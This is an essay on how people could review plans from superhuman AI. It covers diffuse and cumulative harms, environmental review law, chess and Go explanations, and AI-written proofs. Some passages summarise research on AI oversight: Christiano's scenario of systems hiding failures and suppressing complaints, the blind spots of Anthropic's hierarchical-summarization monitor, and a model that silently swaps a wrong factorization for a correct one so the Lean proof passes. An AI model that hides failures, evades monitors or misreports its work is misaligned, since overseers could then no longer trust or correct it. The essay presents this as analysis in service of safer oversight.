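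At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology graduate students had a correlation of only 0.19 with teachers' later ratings. (That comparison covered only 23 of the 111 students.) An equally weighted sum of the students' exam scores, their undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their colleges had a correlation of 0.48 with the teachers' ratings. In all five studies that Dawes tabulated, equal weights did better than the average human judge.

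Dawes explained this by what decision theorists call a flat maximum, meaning that the results hardly change when the weights move slightly away from the best ones. Suppose one person scores options by *X + 2Y* and another by *2X + Y*. They disagree about which factor matters more, but if *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated, their scores still correlate at 0.8.

His best example for plan review comes from Denver, where the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets in 1974 and civil liberties groups objected that these caused far worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets until two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what they wanted a bullet to do. Their main goals were to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those goals. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers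 weighted the goals equally and found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them. The city council accepted it. The optimists would like people and planners to divide the work in the same way, with people choosing the values and planners working out the effects, as the council and the experts did.

Dawes's results do not show that a few variables capture everything that matters. A correlation of 0.48 leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Simple models did better than the judges, but that is a lower standard than faithfulness. Linear models also work best when more of a variable is always better, or always worse, whatever the values of the other variables. A lower water table helps farmers on waterlogged land but harms those on dry land, so nobody can assign a weight to "water table falls by two metres" without knowing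 which kind of land it is.

### Why detail washes out

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) gives a reason from physics to expect that a few variables will often be enough. In one of its models, particles hop along a line of sites. Seven parameters set the chances that a particle stays put or moves one, two or three sites left or right.

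One way to set those parameters is to have each particle move one site left or right with equal probability. Another is to have it stay put three-quarters of the time and otherwise jump two sites, left or right with equal probability. After one step, the two are easy to tell apart. After 100 steps, both have spread the particles into nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 sites. An observer can still measure the average drift and the rate of spreading, but has almost no chance of recovering the details of a single hop.

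Machta and colleagues measure this with the Fisher information matrix *g*. If each parameter θ changes by a small amount δθ, then

*ds² = Σ gᵢⱼ δθᵢ δθⱼ*

where a larger *ds* means that someone who watches the particles can more easily tell that the parameters have changed. The matrix's eigenvectors are independent combinations of the parameters, and its eigenvalues give the importance of each combination. After one step, all the eigenvalues are equal. As more steps pass, they spread out over many orders of magnitude. In a 13-parameter model of a magnet, only two combinations kept their importance when the physicists observed the magnet more and more coarsely. These correspond to the temperature and the external magnetic field. Models of cell signalling and of a neural network have a similar hierarchy.

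Coarse-graining cellular automata simplified a system's states, whereas this result simplifies the settings that govern the system. *Invariance before structure* (2026) draws the same distinction. A plan is largely a set of settings, so the physics suggests that a regional government concerned with the total harvest could ignore each pump's exact schedule.

But the hierarchy appears only when people look at large-scale, collective results. Machta and colleagues found no hierarchy in the hopping model after a single step, or in the magnet when they could observe every site. Likewise, a farmer whose field depends on one pump needs to know that pump's schedule. The important combinations may also lack names. Physicists call one combination of seven hopping probabilities "drift", but a region's future might depend on a weighted mixture of forty quantities that has no name.

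John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed a broader version of the idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. He claims that a system affects distant things only through a small summary of its state, because noise along the way destroys the rest. For example, a car's speed depends on the position of the pedal but hardly on how the pedal's atoms vibrate. Wentworth expects very different minds to settle on similar summaries as their basic concepts. If he is right, much of what a planner knows about the large-scale effects of its plan should fit into concepts that people already have. This remains a hypothesis, and it covers only effects far from their source.

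### Who chose the twelve inputs?

All twelve inputs in the irrigation example concern the valley's own crops and costs. The neighbouring district's drinking water isn't among them, so no amount of testing those inputs would reveal the harm, and nobody would think to ask the clairvoyant about the water.

Experienced people sometimes notice possibilities that an analysis has left out. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* describes a managing director who looked at a draft decision tree for a new product and remembered that the company's previous launch had run into trouble. The analyst then added the possibility of similar trouble to the tree. Reviewers will have no comparable experience to draw on when a plan is unlike any that people have carried out before.

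Dawes thought that people are good at choosing which variables to consider. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the features the doctors had recorded predicted survival. The doctors knew what to look for but were bad at combining it into an overall judgment. Having people choose the variables and a model combine them may not work with a superhuman planner, because the planner would also know better than people what to look for, and reviewers would be tempted to let it choose the variables.

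Whoever writes the list may have reasons to keep it short. In the asbestos example, the company's lawyers advised against putting dollar values on health effects and warned that small changes in wording could greatly affect its liability. The chapter asks whether it is ethical to omit a possible outcome for legal reasons. It also notes that evidence of one health effect doesn't rule out others, so an analysis of lung cancer might miss damage to the nervous system.

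Reviewers could partly protect themselves by writing down what they value before they see the plan, as Denver's policymakers did in effect. Drinking water would be on almost any government's list. The list can be short, and people can write it without the AI's help, because they don't have to guess how a plan might affect each item. Someone still has to work out that a well in one valley would dry up taps in the next, and for a very complicated plan, only the planner may be able to do that. A planner that searches for plans that score well on the listed items also has no reason to protect anything people forgot to list.

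### Is checking easier than producing?

Even if the planner wrote the list, reviewers might notice what is missing when they check the plan. This makes Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, that checking is much easier than producing, important to the case for review. When another reader asked for examples, Christiano drew mostly on fields he had worked in. He said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and that a program is easier to check than to write, especially if the programmer explains it and supplies good tests. Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains their experiments far more easily than anyone could have invented it. Testing a computer chip is much easier than designing and building one.

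Wentworth disagrees, despite his hopes for shared concepts. He thinks expertise is usually no easier to verify than to produce, because the hard part is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) expects that if he picked a random ordinary object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. One example is a desk, chair and screen that hold his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He notices that his neck hurts later, but not the angle. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects the work that people delegate to AI systems to go wrong in the same way.

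Wentworth also doubts that a mathematical proof would help. Suppose an AI system proves that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him by his long-term values. A computer could check every step of the proof, but he says he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof starts from the right ones.

Several commenters replied that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view. Christiano's claim is that checking something is easier than making it. For example, you can tell that a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one, even if the bottle has subtle faults. Wentworth answered that, for AI risk, a single property is enough to block delegation if survival depends on it and people can't easily verify it. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether it builds another AI system.

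Checking most honest work seems easier than producing it, but that doesn't mean a review will succeed. If a plan takes the equivalent of 10,000 years of expert work to produce, and checking it takes 1% as much effort, the review still takes 100 years of expert work.

Wentworth's household examples also prove less than he suggests. A buyer whose only alternative is sitting on the floor should probably take the chair even if it gives them a sore neck, so the flaw matters to the decision only if a better chair was available.

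Other readers objected that Christiano's examples come from honest work. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until one found the error. Kempe made an honest mistake, but in fraud or espionage, working out whether someone is lying can be harder than finding the truth would have been if they weren't involved.

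Christiano conceded that someone could design a useless chip that experts would take for a good one, but he thought this was much harder than designing a good chip. He also thought that recognizing a sound argument that the chip is a fake would be easier than designing the fake. Being able to recognize the argument helps only if somebody produces it, which in Alice's world is the job of the other AI systems.

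### Where the case holds

Nobody has counted how many decisions depend on just two or three tradeoffs. The published examples are mostly decisions that an analyst managed to simplify and thought worth writing up. But they suggest that a short description is likely to work when people already know what they value, can measure the effects themselves and can undo a step that goes wrong.

Suppose a planner proposes new timings for a city's traffic lights. Residents care about journey times, accidents and noise. The city can measure all three, and engineers can restore the old timings overnight. The council doesn't need to know why one light should stay red for four seconds longer. If the summary left something out, the council will probably find out within weeks, with little harm done.

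Mistakes in the irrigation scheme would be harder to undo, because an aquifer can take decades to refill. People can understand a tradeoff between harvests and drinking water, and the government could drill a tenth of the wells first and monitor the water level in the neighboring area. That would reveal a rapid fall, but a slow one might not stand out from ordinary dry years until most of the wells were running.

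A one-year trial of asbestos insulation would have misled the company. Lung cancer can appear decades after a worker breathes in the fibres, so the company would have found its workers healthy at the end of the year and probably kept the insulation.

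## Which harms do plan summaries tend to leave out?

A large harm can escape notice because it comes late, as with asbestos, or because it is diffuse. A diffuse effect is a harm or benefit made up of many small parts, spread over people, places, time or separate plans. A summary that lists only the largest effects will tend to leave out the diffuse ones, even if all its figures are correct.

### Four hundred side effects

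Plan summaries can leave out harms that are small individually but large in total. Suppose a plan gives each of a million people $100 but has 400 side effects, such as a slightly longer wait at the clinic or slightly more expensive bread, that each cost every person the equivalent of 50 cents. If the planner reports only effects worth at least $1 million in total, its summary will include the $100 payments but none of the side effects, which total $500,000 each. Together, the side effects cost each person $200, so the plan leaves everyone $100 worse off.

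*benefit = 1,000,000 × $100 = $100m*

*each side effect = 1,000,000 × $0.50 = $0.5m*

*all side effects = 400 × $0.5m = $200m*

The summary lists a benefit of $100 million and no costs, because every side effect falls below the threshold. The reviewer approves the plan, and everyone ends up $100 poorer. Sensitivity analysis that changes one input at a time wouldn't catch the loss, because no single side effect can shift the result by more than half a million dollars.

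Lowering the threshold, *T*, is of limited help. If a summary omits *m* effects that are each worth less than *T*, they can add up to almost *m × T*. To be sure that 400 omitted costs can't outweigh a benefit of $100 million, the planner would have to set *T* at $250,000 or less. All 400 side effects would then qualify for the summary, making it too long for anyone to read in full.

The result also depends on how the planner groups the effects. If ten of the side effects are delays at ten different offices, a planner that follows the rule will report a cost of $5 million when it counts them as one effect, "time lost in queues", and nothing when it counts them separately.

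### Harms too small to notice

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel. Once all of them have pressed their buttons, the victims are in agony, yet each torturer can truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong for effects that nobody perceives, or because it belongs to a set of acts that together hurt people.

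Some philosophers doubt that a pain can get worse without anyone feeling the difference. A reviewer can usually ignore that dispute when one plan contains all thousand button presses, because the reviewer is judging the agony they cause together. A summary that describes each press accurately ("no victim will notice") would still mislead the reviewer about the total harm.

Harms like this can be just as hard to find afterwards. Suppose a plan raises everyone's yearly risk of death by one in a million in a country of 50 million, killing about 50 people a year. If about 500,000 people die there annually anyway, chance alone will move that number up or down by several hundred, so the extra 50 deaths won't show in the national figures. The city that retimed its traffic lights could learn from experience what the summary had omitted, but here the planner's own calculation may be the only evidence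 of the harm there will ever be.

### Harms that build up

Irrigation water often leaves a little salt in the soil. Suppose this cuts the valley's harvest by 1% a year. After 40 years the harvest will be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, of what it was. An official who compares each harvest with the previous one will see a 1% fall each time, which is smaller than the difference between a wet summer and a dry one.

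The usual way of valuing future costs makes such harms look smaller still. Analysts discount future money because a dollar invested today will be worth more later. At a discount rate of 7% a year, $10 million of damage in 40 years counts as

*$10m / 1.07⁴⁰ ≈ $0.67m*

which is below the $1 million threshold. There are good reasons to discount money, but a reviewer who sees only the discounted figure can't tell a modest loss next year from a ruined valley in 2066. The summary would need to give the date and the full size of the loss as well.

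### Harms that no single plan causes

In the 1950s, a passenger train ran to Ithaca, New York, in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost too much revenue and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers. The economist Alfred Kahn used the case in 1966 to explain what he called the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts his point that if a hundred consumers each choose *x*, and the market responds with one large decision *X*, those same consumers might have voted against *X* if asked.

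Kahn proposed that each resident work out how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. Travellers had not faced that question when they bought a bus ticket on a sunny day. He judged that he would have pledged more than he had been spending on train tickets.

The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment in 1982. Almost half of the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970 through hundreds of separate decisions to convert small tracts, without anyone deciding to destroy that much marsh.

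Planners could repeat this pattern without making any mistakes. Suppose fifteen valleys share one aquifer, and rain adds 10 million cubic metres of water to it a year. Each valley's planner proposes a scheme that pumps 1 million cubic metres a year, and can truthfully write in its summary that the scheme will use a tenth of the yearly recharge. Together, the schemes will take 5 million cubic metres a year more than the rain replaces. If the wells can reach 60 million cubic metres of stored water, they will run dry in twelve years.

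Any ten of these schemes would have been harmless, so no particular scheme can be singled out for rejection. The right decision about each one depends on what happens to the other fourteen, so the ideal decision has to cover the whole set, *d\*(p₁, p₂, …, p₁₅)*. Fifteen reviewers who each read one summary may never be able to make that decision.

### What environmental law tried

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, told agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, whoever carried them out. Its rules defined these as cumulative effects, which could result from "individually minor but collectively significant"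 actions. The first Trump administration deleted this definition in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

Agencies often did a poor job of addressing cumulative impacts. Burris and Canter stated this finding in the title of a 1997 paper, *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments*. Agencies use these shorter documents to decide whether a project needs a full study, so an effect that an assessment misses may never be fully studied.

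The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal of the Council's rules final on 8 January 2026. A federal appeals court had held in 2024 that the Council had no authority to issue binding rules, and President Trump had ordered it in January 2025 to start rescinding them, according to Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026). The Act still applies, but agencies now work mainly from their own procedures, as the law firm Pillsbury explains.

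Congress may narrow the reviews further. Mondaq's *SPEED Act Passes House* reports that a bill the House passed in 2025 would have agencies focus on effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project. The bill's sponsors complain that opponents have used the Act as a weapon to delay energy projects, according to Morales (2025) in *House Committee Advances SPEED Act*. *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill aimed at lowering electricity costs*, from Scripps News, reports that the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a broader bill after the November 2026 midterms and that the bill then went to the House.

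The Senate bill would also affect programmatic reviews, which are well suited to finding combined effects because they cover many related projects at once. As introduced, the bill would let agencies rely on such a review for ten years instead of five unless substantial new information emerged, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews*.

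The sponsors have good reason to limit what they study, since almost any project affects almost everything a little, and studying all of it could take years. But an agency that considered only the close effects of each irrigation scheme would approve all fifteen because each used only a tenth of the groundwater recharge, even though together they would use one and a half times the recharge.

### Harms without an agreed measure

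Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, worries about harms that nobody knows how to measure. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well, so it is very good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly but helps less with goals they can't. He contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and persuading someone with helping them find out what is true.

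In one example from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, law enforcement reduces complaints and increases people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. A reviewer whose summary contained only those two measures would see steady improvement throughout. People can fix bad measures for a while, but Christiano expects this to become too complicated for human reasoning. He thinks there may never be a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

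In the post's comments, Christiano adds that developers could probably build AI systems that avoid obvious atrocities, for instance by having them choose actions whose results look acceptable to people on video. When things went wrong, the videos would still look fine, because seeing the problem would require facts too complicated for people to understand.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, thinks this situation would be unstable. He argues that people with fairly well-aligned AI systems would immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and reverse most of the damage. If people had lost the power to do that, he thinks they would soon lose nearly all control over the future. His argument works only if somebody discovers the damage, which the AI systems could also help with, provided people know to ask. Christiano thinks people will more likely than not solve the problem well enough to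 avoid catastrophe, and he offers the story as a picture of how they might fail.

### Losing the power to object

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose the power that Shulman hopes they would use. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI systems take over the work, a government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to care what its citizens want, as is already the case in some oil states.

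Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully follows its instructions. They also expect losses in one area to cause losses in others, because companies that grow rich from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

A summary of a plan to automate one police department would list lower crime, less corruption and a smaller budget. It would probably leave out that the plan also removes several hundred officers who could have refused an unlawful order, because this loss hardly matters in one town and has no standard unit of measurement. But if every town adopts the plan, the government no longer needs the cooperation of any human police officer.

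Remedies can have the same side effect. If a government replaced lost wages with a payment to every household, the summary would correctly report that nobody goes hungry. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

This kind of omission can do more damage than its size suggests, because it weakens people's ability to correct other omissions. If a summary leaves out that a plan will lower the water table, the neighbours can still protest when their taps run dry, but protesting won't help if an earlier plan has made it ineffective.

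In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from incentives and historical comparisons, and don't measure how much influence people have lost so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes their account, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people gradually lost power. If the resulting disruption slowed that progress or provoked a backlash, people might notice the harm while they could still act. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't. That seems plausible for companies in a competitive market, but less certain for governments, which can sometimes agree on common rules.

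### Putting the small effects back

Several of these harms are easy to restore to a summary once someone looks for them. In the first example, the summary would only need to add that the plan has 400 smaller costs, totaling $200 million, which leave the average person $100 worse off. The reviewer doesn't need to know about the bread or the clinic. A diffuse effect can be described briefly, and this one was left out only because of the reporting threshold.

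However, a total doesn't show who bears the cost. If the whole $200 million fell on 100,000 of the million people, each of them would lose $1,900 overall, and the other 900,000 would gain $100 each. The total would be the same, but many reviewers would see it as a different decision. Adding one sentence about how the gains and losses are distributed would give them the information they need.

Reviewers could also check such a total by picking twenty of the 400 costs at random, investigating those thoroughly and comparing the results with the planner's figures. This would probably expose a planner that systematically halved its estimates, but it would not reveal a side effect missing from the list.

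Reviewers can find combined effects only by looking at many plans together. Four hundred plans form 79,800 pairs, too many to study one by one. A shared record of how much of a resource remains can replace those comparisons, but only if people already track the resource, as they do with water. Each approved scheme in the fifteen valleys would reduce the recharge still available, and the eleventh summary would have to show that none was left.

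It also doesn't work well for harms that people can't put into a common unit. A reviewer can't sensibly subtract the loss of an officer's freedom to refuse an order from a saving in the police budget. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators instead, such as the AI share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. A reviewer could see how much a plan would move each indicator, but would still have to judge how much movement is safe.

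### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic has built a system that looks for harms visible only across many records. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company needed it after October 2024, when it began letting customers have Claude operate a computer. A single request to click a button on a website doesn't show whether it came from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with large numbers of fake clicks.

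The system first uses a language model to reduce each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments), to a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted and any effects outside the conversation. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries at once and writes a second summary of the overall pattern, citing typical interactions so that a person can look them up. The instructions list known harms but also cover anything else that looks clearly harmful. This led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list.

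Anthropic's staff compared summaries of individual interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These figures come from the company that built the system and apply only to the first stage. A summary could count as complete while omitting a detail that was harmless in that interaction but would have mattered across five hundred of them.

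Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the second stage is harder to measure. Their reviewers found its summaries highly reliable, but they examined the underlying interactions when a summary already looked suspicious, so their finding is weak evidence about harmful patterns that looked innocent in the summaries. The system also usually combines the records of one user, so it could miss a harm spread thinly over thousands of users. Another Anthropic tool, Clio, looks for patterns across many users.

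The method summarizes records of past events, which a plan under review doesn't have. Reviewers could give the second stage forecasts instead. A model that read the forecasts for all fifteen irrigation schemes could add up the water, as long as each first-stage summary had kept the figure. But if each planner had assumed that the other fourteen schemes wouldn't go ahead, none of the forecasts would include the wells running dry. Someone would have to forecast the effects of all fifteen together to find out when that would happen.

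## What do chess, Go and machine-written proofs show about explaining superhuman work?

A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, and Go programs overtook the best human players in 2016. A move in either game is a small plan, and everyone can see who won, so the games are a good place to study what explanations a superhuman planner can provide. Since 2026, people have also been able to study long mathematical proofs written by AI systems.

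### What a chess engine can offer

Someone who asks a chess engine (a program that plays chess) why it chose a move can get an evaluation, a best line of play or a search tree.

The evaluation is a number in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, that measures how far ahead a player is. Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, convert an evaluation *c* into a chance of winning with a formula from the chess site Lichess, which simplifies to

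*chance of winning = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))*

A level position gives a win percentage of 50%, and falling a pawn behind lowers it to about 41%. For a player who is ten pawns ahead, giving one back lowers it only from 97.5% to 96.5%. The number shows who is winning and by how much, but not why.

The best line, or principal variation, is the sequence of moves the engine expects if both sides play as well as possible.

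The search tree contains all the lines the engine examined, and a formula has scored the position at the end of each. The chess computer in Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its full answer would be a tree of billions of move sequences. At its fastest, Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person reading one position a second would need more than 1,100 years to read them all.

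### Why a best line is not a reason

An engine's best line is short enough to read, but it omits most of what makes the first move good. Suppose an engine finds a forced checkmate in five moves, and the opponent has about 30 legal replies each time. The opponent replies four times before the mate, so there are about 30⁴ = 810,000 possible sequences of replies. The first move forces checkmate only if there is an answer to every sequence, but the best line shows how to answer only one.

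A chess teacher might instead say, "His knight can't move, because it is shielding the king." That one sentence explains why thousands of the replies fail, including ones the teacher never mentioned. People usually want a reason to cover many cases at once, as this one does. The engine doesn't need such a reason to find the move, and some good moves may not have one.

A best line for the irrigation scheme would be a timeline with wells in the first year, canals in the second and larger harvests from the third. A reviewer who read it would not learn what happens in a drought or why the planner rejected the other well sites.

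### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Professionals avoided such moves because they let the opponent take secure territory along the fourth line. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, called it a very strange move, and his co-commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, was puzzled at first, but soon called the move beautiful and said no human would have played it.

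Commentators soon explained that the stone worked well with AlphaGo's others and gave it influence over the centre, which they said was worth more than the territory AlphaGo gave up. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has since said that the stone turned out to be in just the right place for a fight much later in the game. AlphaGo won, and professionals later studied and copied its style.

An explanation drawn from AlphaGo itself could have contained much less. One of its neural networks estimated how likely a human was to play each move, and David Silver, who led the project, told reporters that the estimate for this move was about 1 in 10,000. The search still selected the move because it led to positions with a higher estimated chance of winning. A complete printout would have contained those numbers and many lines of play, with no mention of influence or the centre.

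The commentators worked out their account from the board, and most of them already knew that AlphaGo had won. The account may well be right, but nobody could check it against anything AlphaGo had calculated. If AlphaGo had lost, the commentators could have explained just as fluently why professionals avoid the fifth line.

AlphaGo's estimates of its chance of winning could also be wrong. In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, Lee played a surprising move of his own, move 78. Hassabis reported that AlphaGo still put its chance of winning at about 70% on move 79, and that the estimate dropped sharply only around move 87. Between those moves, an accurate report of the estimate would have misled anyone who relied on it.

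### Perfect play that nobody can explain

An endgame tablebase lists the correct result for every chess position with only a few pieces left. Programmers build it backwards. They first mark every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force one of those, and so on. If *D(p)* is the number of single moves until mate from a winning position *p*, then

*D(p) = 1 + the smallest D(q), when the winning side is to move*

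*D(p) = 1 + the largest D(q), when the losing side is to move*

where *q* ranges over the positions one move away, counting only those that keep the win when the winning side is to move. The winner takes the shortest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. Tablebases for seven pieces, including the kings, contain a forced mate that takes 549 moves by the winning side.

These moves are certainly correct, but strong players can barely understand them. The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé studied a six-piece ending in which a program by Lewis Stiller had found a win more than 200 moves long. He wrote that the moves were beyond comprehension, and that a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than someone who had learned chess the day before.

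The rules of chess and the backward procedure fit into a short program that generates the whole table, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is low. A computer can also check the table by testing whether each entry fits the entries one move away. But even though no information is missing, neither the program nor the check explains why the king has to step into the corner on move 130.

Some perfect play is easier to learn from. In the 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook while a computer defended from a tablebase written by Ken Thompson. Perfect play would have won in 31 moves, but Browne gave up after 45 because he couldn't finish within the 50 the rules allowed. He studied the ending and tried again from a position that perfect play wins in 30, and he captured the rook on exactly the fiftieth move. People could learn a way to win this ending,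 but it was about twenty moves slower than the best one. A planner might likewise offer a slightly worse plan that people can follow, though nobody knows of such an alternative for the 549-move mate.

### Language models as commentators

Language models can turn an engine's output into sentences. Hebbar and colleagues asked six models to explain moves from 325 positions to an intermediate player, then split the explanations into small true-or-false claims, such as "The queen attacks the bishop on b4". OpenAI's GPT-5.4, one of the six, also checked every model's claims, including its own, using chess software. By this count, GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its claims wrong when it wrote without help, and 9.2% when it could consult an engine and other chess tools.

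The tools helped even more with verdicts, but they didn't help GPT-5.4 mention more of what an expert thought mattered. With an engine's help, its score for picking out bad moves rose from 12.5 to 97.6 out of 100. For 125 of the positions, Hebbar and colleagues also had a list of the points an expert had made about the move. GPT-5.4 covered 44.6% of these points without tools and 44.0% with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools did best, at 60.9%.

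These figures are approximate. Each list came from a single expert source, so a model got no credit for a different but sound analysis. The grading model was stricter about coverage than human players were, but too lenient about errors. It missed 21% of a small set of claims that four experienced players had all confidently marked as false.

Fluent commentary can hide such errors. Hebbar and colleagues tested GCC-Eval, a 2025 grading method in which a language model scores commentary using engine analysis. They gave it 264 commentaries in which at least half the claims were false, and it rated 39.8% of those commentaries highly relevant. *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (2022) shows that the mismatch between verdict and reasons is older than these models. In one of its examples, an engine-guided commentator correctly called a move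 good and then wrote something false about it.

Another approach is to connect the engine directly to the language model. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built QUEEN, which reads the internal representations of a neural chess engine called Leela and produces a move, a best line and an explanation. QUEEN plays about as well as a typical grandmaster. In positions from ordinary human games, 97.1% of its first moves were free of serious mistakes, but only 66.6% of its full lines were. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much weaker player, graded both systems' explanations on their use of chess concepts. It gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61, but it may have favoured its own style.

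When at least five moves were almost equally good, QUEEN chose a different one from Leela 53.8% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela's choice and then make up an explanation for it. That is good for a chess student, who wants a sound move and a sound explanation. But someone who wanted to know why Leela chose its move would often get QUEEN's explanation of a different move.

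### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a solution to an operator algebra problem open since the 1940s.

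Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language for stating theorems exactly and writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results, no matter who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether any person can follow it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

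OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised fourteen others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Scientific American credited outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version, and he expects some of them to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

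*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking tool, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions held after revision. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture after twelve rounds of checks by leading AI models had found none. These case studies don't give a general error rate, but they show that a machine-written proof in ordinary prose can pass many reviews and still be wrong.

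Understanding the manuscripts has been harder than counting their errors. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through the roughly 40 pages of abstracts was overwhelming. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he saw cited other people's work better, and Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began "a new era" for mathematics.

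Some mathematicians are now trying to extract the ideas. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searches 38 of the 372 families for new lemmas and constructions that others could reuse, partly so that readers can grasp a paper without first reconstructing every argument. Xie's judgments about what is new are provisional.

### What Lean does and doesn't check

Lean checks only the formal proof, so the proof in the written paper may be different and wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a school-level theorem, that *x³ − x² − x + 1* is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof that factorized the expression as *(x − 1)(x + 1)²*, which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the product is −1 and the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factors,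 *(x − 1)²(x + 1)*, and returned a valid proof that Lean accepted.

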